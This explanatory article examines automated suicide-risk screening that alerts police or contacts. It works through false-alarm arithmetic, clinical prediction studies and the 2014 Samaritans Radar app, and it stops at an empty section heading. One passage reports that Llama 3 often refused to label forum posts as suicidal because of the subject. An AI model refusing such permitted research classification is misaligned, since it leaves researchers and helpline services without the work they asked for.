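# Automated mental-health screening that alerts the authorities: false alarms, surveillance and the case against emergency escalation

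## How a screening-and-alert system works and how its errors are counted

Automated suicide-risk screening uses software to search what people write for signs that they may attempt suicide. Social networks run it on posts, schools on pupils' documents and messages, and chatbot companies on conversations. Often a detection only brings up a helpline number on the screen. Sometimes a company or school gives the person's identity or location to the police or an ambulance service without the person's consent. Most of the controversy is about this step, called emergency escalation. Supporters argue that a quick visit may save lives, while opponents point to false alarms, police encounters that go badly, detention in hospital, and the risk that users who fear being watched may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts at all.

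### One post, step by step

Suppose a woman writes on a social network that she cannot go on like this. None of her friends reports the post, but a suicide-risk classifier processes it along with everything else that users published that hour. The classifier is software that scores a text, or a person's texts, for signs that the writer may attempt suicide.

The classifier uses more than the woman's sentence. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018), an engineering account that the company has since marked as possibly outdated, describes one such system. The software cut each post into chunks of text and gave each chunk a positive weight if it appeared more often in posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, and a negative weight if it appeared more often in other posts. A second classifier scored the comments. Facebook later added neural networks, which can match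 meanings as well as words, to both classifiers. A final model combined the scores with the hour, the day of the week and the type of post. The system included comments because friends often know more than the post reveals. They tended to ask where the writer was when the danger was imminent, and to offer a phone call when the post was less urgent. A friend's worried reply would therefore raise the woman's score.

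That score measures how closely her post resembles earlier posts that people had judged suicidal, not the probability that she will attempt suicide.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a post. A flag marks a text or a person for attention before anyone has acted. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who were joking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) states: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds. Besides accuracy, health systems that score patients' records for suicide risk consider how many people their staff can contact and how well the contact works, according to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*.

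False flags arise because words are a poor guide to intent. Card (2018), then a director of product management at Facebook, gives the example in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* of a user who has so much homework that they want to kill themselves. Card wrote that the model at first caught too many harmless posts of this kind to be useful to reviewers. The team improved it by training it on posts that users had reported and reviewers had cleared. Other sources of error are harder to remove. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) lists quotation, sarcasm, fiction and discussion of another person, any of which can also mislead a human reader.

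If the woman's post passes the threshold, a human reviewer reads it and decides what happens next. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) describes software that automatically ordered the queue of reported posts for reviewers and a tool that gave them quicker access to first responders' contact details. Posts that looked serious went to a second review for possible intervention in person.

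The reviewer can choose among several responses. The mildest is to show the woman helpline numbers and a prompt to write to a friend. A stronger one is to alert somebody she picked in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this option for adults who opt in. When the software detects talk of self-harm that may signal a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. A small trained team reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and the contact receives a short notice without any of the conversation. For a teenager with a linked account, the alert can go to a parent. The strongest response is to call the police.

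Clinicians match the response to the severity of the risk. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) set out four levels in *Beyond the Flag*. A post that mentions suicide without any sign of personal risk calls only for available resources. Passive suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of death without a plan, calls for a direct conversation, a safety plan and a follow-up appointment. Active thoughts with signs of preparation call for prompt evaluation. A recent or imminent attempt is an emergency. When they tested commercial moderation services on posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the services distinguished severe cases from mild ones fairly well but put too many posts in the most severe level. A system with that fault can correctly detect that a person is suffering but send the wrong kind of help.

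If the reviewer calls the police, the company passes on what it knows of the woman's identity and whereabouts, and officers make a wellness check (or welfare check), a visit to see whether she is safe. They may find her asleep, annoyed, or in the middle of a suicide attempt. Where the law allows, they may take her to hospital against her will for psychiatric evaluation or treatment (involuntary hospitalisation). The company has no control over what the officers do and may never learn the outcome, in which case it cannot count its own errors.

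### What "in danger" means

Counting errors requires defining what the system is supposed to find, and "in danger" can mean at least three things: that a person has suicidal thoughts, will attempt suicide at some point, or is attempting it now. The base rate, the share of the screened population that meets the definition, differs enormously among the three.

SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and substance use, reports survey figures for 2025. In the past year 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted it. Among people aged 12 to 17 the figures were 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%. So about six adults had serious thoughts for every one who made an attempt. The number attempting on any given day is far smaller again. If each of the 2.3 million adults made one attempt, and the attempts fell evenly over the year, about 6,300 adults would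 attempt suicide on an average day, or roughly one in 42,000. (The survey relies on answers from living people, so it misses those who died.)

A company's claim that most of the people it flagged were suicidal may be true under the first definition, even if the company sent police to hundreds of people who were in no immediate danger.

### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

Two numbers describe a classifier's performance at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it does not flag. A police dispatcher would instead want to know how likely it is that a flagged person is in danger. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are in danger.

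PPV follows from the other quantities by counting. Take a population of N people, a share p of whom are in danger. The system correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. It wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of the rest. Divide the true flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

PPV = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The base rate p appears in both terms, and when it is very small, false flags far outnumber true ones. The table applies one imaginary classifier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, to the SAMHSA figures. No real classifier would detect all four conditions equally well, but using the same sensitivity and specificity for each isolates the effect of the base rate.

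| Condition sought | Adults: base rate | Adults: PPV | Ages 12–17: base rate | Ages 12–17: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide, past year | 5.3% | 82% | 10.3% | 90% |
| Made a plan, past year | 1.8% | 59% | 5.1% | 81% |
| Attempted, past year | 0.9% | 42% | 2.9% | 70% |
| Attempting on a given day | about 0.0024% | 0.2% | about 0.008% | 0.6% |

Police visits are meant for the bottom row, or something near it. Accuracy figures in research papers usually concern the rows above.

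### A worked example

A hypothetical platform has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are in an emergency in a given month. This base rate of one in 10,000 is the figure OpenAI uses when it compares its own detection problem to testing for a rare disease. Sensitivity is again 80% and specificity 99%, which would be a very good result. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reports that the measured sensitivity of suicide prediction is generally below 50%.

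The classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 people in an emergency and misses 200. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 users, producing 99,990 false alarms. Of the 100,790 people flagged, 800 are in an emergency, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 0.8%.

Improving sensitivity barely raises the PPV, which would reach only 1.0% even if the classifier found every person in an emergency. Specificity matters much more, and it would have to reach about 99.992% for even half of the flags to be correct.

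Nobody proposes to send the police to all 100,790 homes, so reviewers check the flags first. Suppose they keep 90% of the true flags and clear 95% of the false ones. They then pass on 720 people in an emergency and about 5,000 who are not, which raises PPV to about 12.6%, sixteen times what it was. But they also clear 80 people whom the classifier had rightly flagged, so the system now misses 280 of the 1,000 people in an emergency. At five minutes a flag, this one platform needs about 8,400 hours of review a month, the work of some fifty full-time staff, and more than 99% of the flags they read are false.

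### Why the reviewers' figure is optimistic

The 95% in this example is a rate among flagged posts. If a company instead took the figure from a test on ordinary posts, it would be assuming that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, which statisticians call conditional independence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* treats this as the simplest assumption when one test follows another, and positive correlation as the more plausible one.

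The classifier has already removed the easy cases, so the harmless posts that reach the reviewers are those that look dangerous. They look dangerous to people for much the same reasons that the classifier scored them highly. Similarly, in tuberculosis testing, another lung infection can cause the symptoms, the abnormal X-ray and the raised blood marker all at once, so a second test often repeats the first one's error. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* gives this example and notes that such correlation lowers the specificity of tests done in sequence.

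Facebook linked the two stages even more closely by training its classifier on its reviewers' past decisions, so the classifier also learned their habitual mistakes.

The flag itself can also sway a reviewer, because people tend to defer to machines, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Mammograms aren't posts, and the researchers had invented the AI product, but content reviewers on a tight schedule are probably susceptible too. The opposite error is also possible. Someone who clears harmless posts all day may stop expecting a real case and miss it, which would push the share of real cases caught below 90%.

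The one benefit of correlation is that reviewers may keep more than 90% of the true flags, because the people in danger whom the classifier finds are likely to have written plainly, which makes them easier to recognise. But even if reviewers kept all 800 true flags, clearing only 80% of the false ones would leave PPV at about 3.8%.

### When a visit is worth making

The percentage alone doesn't show whether 12.6% is good enough. Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis, and Pauker and Kassirer worked out an answer in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

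Let B be the net benefit of a visit to a person who is in danger: how much better off they are than they would have been without it. Let H be the net harm of a visit to a person who is not. If the probability of danger is p, the expected gain is p × B and the expected loss is (1 − p) × H. The visit does more good than harm, on average, only when the gain is larger, and rearranging the inequality gives the rule:

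escalate only if p > H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same bar as 1/(1 + B/H), so only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. If a needless visit does one twentieth as much harm as a well-aimed visit does good, the bar is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it does one fifth as much harm, the bar is 1/6, or 16.7%. The imaginary platform, at 12.6%, is above the first bar and below the second. It breaks even when the harm is about one seventh of the benefit. If its reviewers clear only 80% of the false flags, it falls below both bars.

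*Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same rule, treats the ratio as subjective and expects it to vary between clinicians and between patients. In an emergency escalation, the interests of the company and the flagged person differ more than those of a doctor and a patient. The company faces blame if it ignores a post and the writer dies. The flagged person suffers the harm of an unwanted visit, which depends on who they are and how the local police behave. A company that sets the threshold according to its own fear of blame will set it too low for many of its users.

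PPV is an average over the 5,720 people who get through review. A few of them will have described an attempt under way, but most will have written something ambiguous. The rule applies to each person's probability, so a company could escalate only the clearest few hundred cases and meet almost any threshold, but it would miss many more people in danger. To pick out those cases, it would need calibrated scores, meaning that about one in ten people with a 10% score really is in danger. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, complain that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration.

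B also depends on the alternative. If a message from a friend would have helped the woman as much as two officers at the door, the visit adds nothing and B is zero, even if she was in real danger.

If "in danger" means "will attempt suicide unless somebody steps in", the system detects the same outcome that the visit is supposed to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the usual rule then counts that outcome twice. Under their alternative, treatment is worthwhile only if the person's risk without it exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion by which it cuts the risk. Suppose that a visit does one hundredth as much harm as an attempt and reduces the risk of an attempt by a fifth. The threshold is 0.01/0.2, so the visit is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above 5%. If the visit reduces the risk by only one fiftieth, the threshold rises to 50%.

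The rule also leaves out everyone who never gets a visit. If H is one twentieth of B, the platform's screening produces 720B of benefit and 250B of harm each month, a surplus of 470B. Any loss to the other users, from reduced privacy and from things they leave unsaid, must be subtracted from that surplus. With 10 million users, the surplus disappears if the average monthly loss per person exceeds about one twenty-thousandth of B.

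### Two routes to an argument against escalation

A critic of emergency escalation can accept that a visit helps a person who is really in danger, but argue that too few of the flagged people are, so p is below the bar. A defender can reply by improving the classifier, hiring more reviewers or escalating fewer cases, or can lower the bar by choosing a milder response. Seyedsalehi and Fazel make this last point about prediction in general. They say that a low PPV may not matter if the label does no harm and the response has other benefits, and cite an economic study of US primary care in which safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective at a PPV of only 0.8% for suicide attempts, the same as the imaginary platform's PPV before human review. But a phone call from a clinic is a much milder response than a police visit. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a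 study of risk prediction from health records, rules out relying on such models for coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds, because of the low PPV and the potential for harm, but allows that low-risk interventions may still use them.

The other argument concerns the benefit, B, and does not depend on false alarms. If a visit does little for people who really are in danger, B is small and the bar is high. If B is zero, the bar is 100%. If B is negative, because a forced visit or a hospital stay leaves such people worse off on average, even a perfect classifier could not justify the visit. Better software would not answer this argument, so the defender needs evidence that people who receive visits fare better than similar people who do not.

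Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for a Dutch youth forum. In *Reading Between the Signs*, they ask whether an early-warning system identifies risk with good precision, whether intervening is likely to reduce the harm, and whether the system conflicts with norms of privacy. They write that their own research addresses only the first question. *Suicide prediction models*, a critical review, finds the second question unanswered across the field. It concludes that nobody can yet fairly assess what better prediction tools would be worth, because there is no evidence on whether preventive interventions work.

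## What studies find about the accuracy of suicide prediction

The classifier on the imaginary platform flagged 80% of the people in an emergency and 1% of everyone else, so a person in an emergency was 80 times as likely to be flagged as a person who was not. Statisticians call this figure, the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, the positive likelihood ratio. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Spittal and colleagues, pooled published results for real models and found much lower ratios, between 6.5 and 9.9.

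### Models built on medical records

The meta-analysis by Spittal's team covers 53 studies, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The models mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registers. The team counted only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm, and left out studies that relied on self-reports.

A study's design strongly affects its results. A cohort study follows a group of patients and records who later harms themselves. A case-control study compares people who have already harmed themselves with others, often in equal numbers, which makes self-harm look far more common than it is. In a French case-control study of 390 emergency patients, a quarter of whom were cases, the model had a PPV of 97%. Spittal and colleagues removed part of this distortion by recalculating every PPV at the base rate they found in cohort studies.

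| Outcome | Study design | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.7% | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | Cohort | 2.1% | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | Case-control | 2.1% | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either | Cohort | 1.6% | 46% | 93% | 9% |

In the cohort studies, the models classified more than half of the people who later died or went to hospital as low risk. Of every 100 people whom a model classified as high risk for suicide, about 94 did not die by suicide in the period studied (a positive predictive value of about 6%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 14%). The older questionnaires that clinicians fill in by hand are about as accurate.

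Most of these models scored patients. To estimate how they would perform in other groups, Spittal and colleagues applied a likelihood ratio of 10 to groups with different base rates. PPV was 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population. Among people leaving hospital after self-harm, it was 17% for suicide within a year and 66% for repeated self-harm. The 66% figure depends on a whole year of follow-up, but hospital staff deciding whom to watch closely need to know the risk over the next few days or weeks. Among people leaving a psychiatric ward, 6.5% harm themselves within a year and 2.1% within four weeks. At the four-week rate, even a ratio of 20, twice what the models achieved, gives a PPV of 30%. A social network screens a group much closer to the general population and tries to predict risk over hours.

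The studies are weak. The team rated three of the 53 at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 as unclear. It had to exclude another 48 because they reported too little to reconstruct their results, and it could not correct for several studies drawing on the same health system. Some of the team's choices favoured the models. For example, when a study gave results for several follow-up periods, the team used the longest, which produces the highest PPV.

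Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate either to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets treatment. The algorithms met one of twelve standard principles for a screening programme and partly met another. The researchers advise clinicians to stop sorting patients who come to hospital after self-harm into high and low risk, and to give all of them an assessment of their needs, treatment for problems that can be changed, such as drinking or a troubled relationship, and aftercare that has worked in trials. They also worry that a low score falsely reassures staff.

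### Five models that worked on new patients

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models, including ones built with conventional statistics, and found that only 14 had undergone external validation, meaning a test on patients outside the data used to develop them. Five of those 14 both ranked patients well by risk and gave probabilities that roughly matched what happened.

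One is OxMIS, which estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with severe mental illness. It uses 17 facts about a patient's social circumstances, criminal record, family and illness. Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland*, tested it on Finnish patients. The other four, by Simon and colleagues in the United States, estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or death in the 90 days after a medical or mental-health visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues gave only the two OxMIS validations a low risk of bias. (Two members of the review team, Fazel and Fanshawe, had helped to build OxMIS.)

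Their main measure of ranking is the C index, the chance that a model scores a person who later had the outcome above a person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The median in external validations was 0.81, similar to models of heart and lung disease, so the team says that blanket pessimism about suicide prediction goes against the evidence.

The two reviews can both be right, because the C index does not account for the base rate. Simon's model of suicide after a mental-health visit is one of the five that Seyedsalehi and colleagues commend. Spittal's table lists the same study with a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 96% and a PPV of 0.3%. A flagged visit was about eleven times as likely to precede a suicide as an average one, but there were still about 300 flagged visits for each death. The predicted probabilities are also least reliable for the highest scores, where a hospital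 would most want to act. In the external test, Simon's suicide models overstated the risk by a factor of two to four for the top 0.5% of scores.

Such a model could reasonably help an understaffed clinic decide whom to phone first or see sooner. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that the alternative is usually a clinician's unaided judgement, which may be no better and is harder to check. Spittal would reply that the clinic should offer the call to everyone, and where it has the staff to do that, the score seems to add little. Neither side proposes sending anyone to a patient's door. A model that estimates risk over 90 days or a year doesn't show whether someone is in danger tonight, and a social network holds hardly any of the 17 facts that OxMIS needs.

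Results for teenagers look better. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, pooled 42 studies of 1.4 million people aged 11 to 20 and found a C index of 0.84 for suicide attempts and 0.77 for suicidal ideation, with a sensitivity of 80% for attempts. But only five of the studies tested a model on outside data. Nine were cross-sectional, meaning they measured the warning signs and the outcome at the same time, so they don't show that a model can predict a later attempt.

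### Why online text is harder to judge

Researchers can count the errors of a model that predicts suicide from medical records by checking its predictions against later hospital records and death registers. They can seldom do this for a classifier of online posts, because they don't know which anonymous forum users later attempted suicide.

Researchers usually test classifiers against a substitute for suicidal behavior, such as a clinician's or trained annotator's judgment of how suicidal the writer of each post seems. Some datasets label every post in a suicide forum as suicidal and posts from other forums as harmless, so a classifier can do well by learning how the forums differ in style. In either case, a high score means agreement with the labels. A classifier that agreed perfectly with a psychiatrist would repeat the psychiatrist's mistakes, and nobody knows how common those are. One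 exception is a 2018 study by Coppersmith and colleagues of people who had attempted suicide, but their posts may already have mentioned the attempt.

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019) noted in *Suicidal Ideation Detection* that the field had few shared tests and that models sometimes picked up statistical cues without understanding what a writer intended. Models have since improved a great deal, but the labels have the same weakness.

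In Blum and colleagues' study of a Dutch youth forum, the label is far removed from suicide itself, because it records only whether a user ever wrote a post classified as suicidal. The children's helpline De Kindertelefoon runs the forum for people aged 12 to 18. Two annotators each labelled the same 100 posts and agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They discussed their disagreements, and one of them labelled the remaining training posts. The team trained a language model on these labels and used it to classify the whole forum, which gave 284 users with at least one suicidal post and 7,256 with none.

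A second model, EARLY-SIB, used only what each user had written before any such post to predict who would go on to write one. It identified 71% of them, with a PPV of 10%. The published figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the other users, so on this forum it would flag roughly 2,000 young people to find the 200 who would write such a post. Its likelihood ratio is a little under 3. The outcome it predicted was a post that another classifier considered suicidal. Blum and colleagues caution that such a post does not confirm an attempt and that the absence of one does not rule out risk. They suggest linking posts to clinical records where law and ethics allow it.

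They also argue that finding cases matters more than avoiding false alarms, because missing a child in danger is much worse than checking on one who is fine. That is reasonable when a flag only leads a moderator to look at some posts, as they intend. A false alarm does much more harm when it leads to the police.

### Two tests on posts that clinicians labelled

In September 2026, two groups published results on Reddit posts that clinicians had sorted into the same four levels of severity, from a bare mention of suicide to an attempt.

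Krishnan and colleagues used 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people in crisis. One psychiatrist labelled all of them. Two more labelled a sample of 20, and the three never differed by more than one level on any post. The team then compared OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for self-harm content, with general language models given written clinical definitions of the levels.

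The researchers scored each system by macro F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV into a number between 0 and 1 and gives each level equal weight. The moderation service scored 0.395, and the best language model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.562. The service put 69 of the 123 planning posts in the attempt level, along with 21 of the 54 posts that expressed only thoughts. Some of these errors may come from the cut-off scores, which the researchers chose by hand because the service doesn't report levels. The best model gave four posts in ten the wrong level, though it was seldom off by more than one level.

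The comparison favours the language models, as the paper acknowledges, because the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the definitions the models received. Part of their lead may therefore come from having the labeller's own criteria. The paper also says that it measures agreement with a clinician's reading of one post, "not suicide risk".

*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in a public competition that used 1,635 posts by 153 people. Entrants had to predict the risk level, pick out the words that justified it and identify clinical factors such as hopelessness or a recent loss. The system came third of 53 and scored 0.82 on risk level. That score can't be compared with Krishnan's, because the posts are different and the competition's scoring gives common risk levels more weight.

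The paper is more useful for showing how easily such scores mislead. The researchers tried 31 standard techniques for improving a classifier, and five reliably helped. When they ran the same training setup three times, changing only the random starting point, scores on the clinical factors ranged from 0.52 to 0.61, a wider gap than most of the improvements they were testing for. They also found that posts by the same person resemble each other, so a test that puts one person's posts in both the training and the test data rewards a model for recognising the writer. To avoid this, they kept each person's posts in only one of the two sets.

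Among 163 pairs of nearly identical posts, the annotators also gave the two posts different risk levels in about one pair in 15. These pairs came from a few authors and aren't a random sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Both groups warn against acting on such output automatically. Krishnan and colleagues worry about over-response. They write that an unwarranted psychiatric evaluation, a call to an emergency contact, or the loss of a place where the person had felt safe to talk can put people off seeking help later, and that surveillance could do the same. Shelat and colleagues write that their system's risk levels contain too many mistakes to justify any step by themselves, and that no system of this kind should trigger action about a person unless a human has read the post. They want such tools kept inside services that people have chosen to use, and they object to scanning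 people who never asked for it, even when the posts are public. They also worry that highlighting the words behind each risk level, as their system does, may lead reviewers to stop reading the rest of the post.

### New platforms, languages and groups

A company will usually run a classifier on text unlike the text it was tested on. Krishnan and colleagues tested this on a small scale by moving from long Reddit posts to 405 single sentences written by a clinician, some with no reference to suicide. On the simpler task of separating the two severe levels from the two mild ones, the moderation service's F1 fell from 0.86 to between 0.40 and 0.43, because it rated too many of the milder sentences as severe. The language models still performed well. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering made it worse on the Reddit posts and better on the sentences, so the best way of prompting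 depends on the kind of text. Neither set resembles chatbot conversations. Blum and colleagues tested their model only on one forum, where young people talk about their troubles, and its PPV would be lower on a general social network.

Models that use medical records also have trouble predicting accurately in new settings. One of Simon's models underestimated risk at a new American centre until researchers adjusted it, and a model by Walsh and colleagues gave badly wrong probabilities in two external tests. Of the 29 external validations that Seyedsalehi and colleagues found, 26 used American data.

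Researchers have studied errors by group much less than overall accuracy. The clearest warning in Spittal's table comes from an American Indian health service in the south-western United States, where a model found 37% of the patients who later harmed themselves and wrongly flagged 28% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. A flag raised a patient's chance of self-harm only from 1.9% to 2.5%. An average over 53 studies hides results like this, although this one covers a single service and a single model, and Spittal's team could not assess bias within individual algorithms.

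There is little evidence on how accuracy for online text differs between demographic groups. Shelat and colleagues ran no analysis by group. Krishnan and colleagues used only English text and name uneven errors between groups as a foreseeable harm. Such analysis is difficult partly because forum users are often anonymous, so researchers would have to guess their ethnicity, dialect or sex before comparing errors. A company that knows its users' ages and locations could compare errors across some groups.

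Before training their own detector, Blum and colleagues asked Llama 3, a general model from Meta, whether each Dutch forum post was suicidal. It found about a third of the suicidal posts when the instructions were in English, but only 2% when the same instructions were in Dutch. It often refused to answer because of the subject. The model was small and is now old, and after training on the forum's posts it found 91%. But a company that had tested it only in English would have missed this problem.

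### What better language models change

Current language models are good at telling whether a post that mentions suicide is about the writer's own suicidal thoughts, which Facebook's first system did poorly. In Krishnan's test, the lowest level consisted of posts by people worried about a friend, sharing a helpline number or discussing suicide in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.79 on these posts, compared with about 0.40 for the moderation service. On the Dutch forum, the trained detector also did well (0.88) on posts that used the language of suicide without describing the writer's own thoughts. Neither group set out to test jokes or quoted lyrics, but a model that can tell a worried friend from a person in danger can probably recognise a complaint about homework. Fewer false alarms of this kind would save reviewers a lot of work.

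Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.05 per thousand posts in Krishnan's test, so screening every post on a network with 100 million posts a day would cost about $105,000 a day. Because of that cost, a network would probably run a cheap classifier on every post and a better model only on the posts the classifier flags. The better model could then clear false alarms but couldn't recover a person whom the classifier missed.

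It also leaves the base rate unchanged. For half its flags to be right, the imaginary platform needed a specificity of about 99.992%, or one false alarm in every 12,500 harmless users. A language model might conceivably reach that, but checking would require correct labels for well over 100,000 ordinary users, and the clinicians in the competition data did not always give near-identical posts the same label. Krishnan's 516 posts include no ordinary text, and the group says its results cannot be used to predict how many alerts a working system would raise or how many would be right. It is now collecting posts from ordinary forums to measure that.

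Some people write nothing that a model could read. Blum and colleagues cite research in which 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts in their medical records or to an interviewer. That figure comes from clinical settings. Some of those people may have told friends online what they kept from a doctor, which is the best argument for screening online text. More than two thirds of people who die by suicide had no contact with mental-health services in their last year, so screening medical records would not identify them either. But a crisis can also begin hours after a person's last post, following a bereavement or a night of drinking.

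## Samaritans Radar, 2014: alerts to a Twitter user's followers

The British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. It scanned Twitter for signs that somebody was struggling to cope and emailed people who followed them. The app was based on the hope that people will tell friends online what they keep from a doctor. It never contacted the police or an ambulance service. Samaritans suspended it nine days after the launch, following protests from many Twitter users, including people with mental illness.

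### From a phrase to an email

Anyone with a Twitter account could subscribe through the charity's website. The app then scanned the public tweets of every account the subscriber followed for listed phrases such as "help me", "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". If a tweet contained one, the app emailed the subscriber a link to it. At the launch, Samaritans (2014) described this as a second chance to see a tweet that a friend might have missed. The charity knew of people who had written about suicide on Twitter, received no reply and then taken their own lives, according to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016).

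The blogger celesteh (2014) signed up to see what the alerts were like. The email said that someone the blogger followed "may be going through a tough time" and linked to a page showing the tweet, with the question "Are you worried about this Tweet?" Clicking yes brought up advice to read the person's other tweets, send a gentle message, ask a mutual friend and suggest the helpline. One alert came about 20 minutes after the tweet and another after seven minutes.

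The charity's staff did not read the tweets. On Facebook, a reviewer checked what the software flagged before anyone called for outside help, but Radar left that check to the subscriber. A false alarm therefore reached one of the tweet author's followers before anyone could spot it.

### Why it misfired

Jonathan Scourfield of Cardiff University explained in PsyPost's *How suicide prevention app alerts you to signs of distress on Twitter* (2014) that his team drew some of the phrases from its analysis of the language on specialist websites that people visit to express suicidal thoughts. After a test with 300 young people, the developers refined the list to remove some of the false alarms.

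The origin of the list probably explains much of the trouble. On a website for people with suicidal thoughts, almost anyone who writes "hate myself" is in distress, but on Twitter people who are well use the same words, and a phrase list can't distinguish them. BBC Newsbeat's *Samaritans suicide prevention app* gave Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, the example of a viewer who hated themselves for loving the television programme Gogglebox. Ferns replied that the app was learning to recognise some sarcasm and that a mention of football, for instance, would show the writer wasn't entirely serious. But What Mobile reported that, by the charity's own account, the algorithm could not detect sarcasm, so it asked subscribers to judge.

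Song lyrics and film quotations could also trigger an alert, as Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) pointed out. Scourfield admitted that it was hard to exclude flippant remarks about, say, a boring maths lesson. The first alert celesteh received was for a tweet complaining that a Samaritans billboard was no substitute for mental-health funding.

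According to Engadget, about 3,000 people had activated the app by 2 November, and it was tracking 1.64 million accounts. That was about 550 accounts for each user, and the owners of those accounts had not chosen to use Radar.

The press reported that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, but the evidence for this figure is weak. Digiday (2014) credited it to the technology site The Register. A reader commenting on *Samaritans Radar*, Jon Baines's (2014) early legal critique of the app, wrote that a media report had counted 10 suicidal people among the 258 accounts flagged on the first day. That is 3.9%, so this count may be the source of the figure. None of these sources explains who decided which alerts were genuine. If the subscribers did, by clicking yes, the 4% is the share of flagged tweets that worried a follower, and the share of writers in danger could be smaller.

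Radar could be wrong this often while flagging only a small share of accounts. Adrian Short's petition to Twitter, *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), put the number of accounts under scrutiny on 30 October at more than 900,000. If the app was scanning even a third of them on the first day, 258 flags would be fewer than one per thousand accounts.

If the response is as mild as a message from a friend, 4% of alerts being correct might be good enough. By the threshold rule, alerts at that rate do more good than harm if a false one does less than about one twenty-fourth as much harm as a correct one does good. Being asked "are you all right?" for no reason is a small nuisance, assuming the person asking is a friend.

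### Followers who are not friends

Twitter users mostly don't choose who follows them, though the launch announcement called the people whom the app scanned "your friends". On the day of the launch, a former Samaritans volunteer asked in a blog post that Responsible Data quotes, "What if your stalker was a follower?" A hostile follower could use the alerts to learn when somebody was at their lowest. In 2011 a stalker had used the tweets of the blogger bearfacedlady (2014) against her, and the police had advised her to lock her account, which hides tweets from everyone but approved followers. When she objected to Radar, the charity also told her to lock her account.

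An unwelcome subscriber could be the writer's boss as well as a stalker, but the guidance that celesteh saw didn't consider bosses. A boss could learn from a charity's email that an employee may be in distress, which the employee probably didn't intend to reveal.

The Journal's *Samaritans seeks legal advice over controversial new 'suicide prevention app'* (2014) reports that the charity responded to concerns about bullying by saying victims should report it to Twitter. Reporting would help only after the abuse had happened, and victims would have no way of knowing that Radar had prompted the abuse.

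However, the danger is easy to overstate. The reader who reported the first-day count in a comment on Baines's post also doubted that stalkers would need an app, since they tend to read every tweet anyway. This is probably right about an obsessive stalker, but less so about a casual bully who follows hundreds of people. The regulator that later examined Radar knew of no complaint indicating that it had caused anyone damage and distress. Radar had only 3,000 subscribers and ran for nine days, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the design was safe, but the misuse remained a prediction.

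### Writing less

Some users said they would be less open on Twitter. The Guardian's *Samaritans Radar* (2014) quotes one who already avoided tweeting much about their mental health after being told off for negativity, and who was put off even more by the app. Short reported that many people using the app's hashtag intended to censor themselves or leave Twitter, and that some had become less willing to phone the helpline. These are statements of intention, made during a dispute and partly gathered by a campaigner. Nobody measured whether people actually wrote less, though researchers have tried to do so in other settings.

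People with mental illness had formed networks of support on Twitter, and they often used the phrases on Radar's list with each other, so the app was likely to flag people who were already getting help from friends there. Responsible Data argues that the developers mistook any despairing tweet for a cry for help, when some people only wanted to say how they felt.

### The opt-out list

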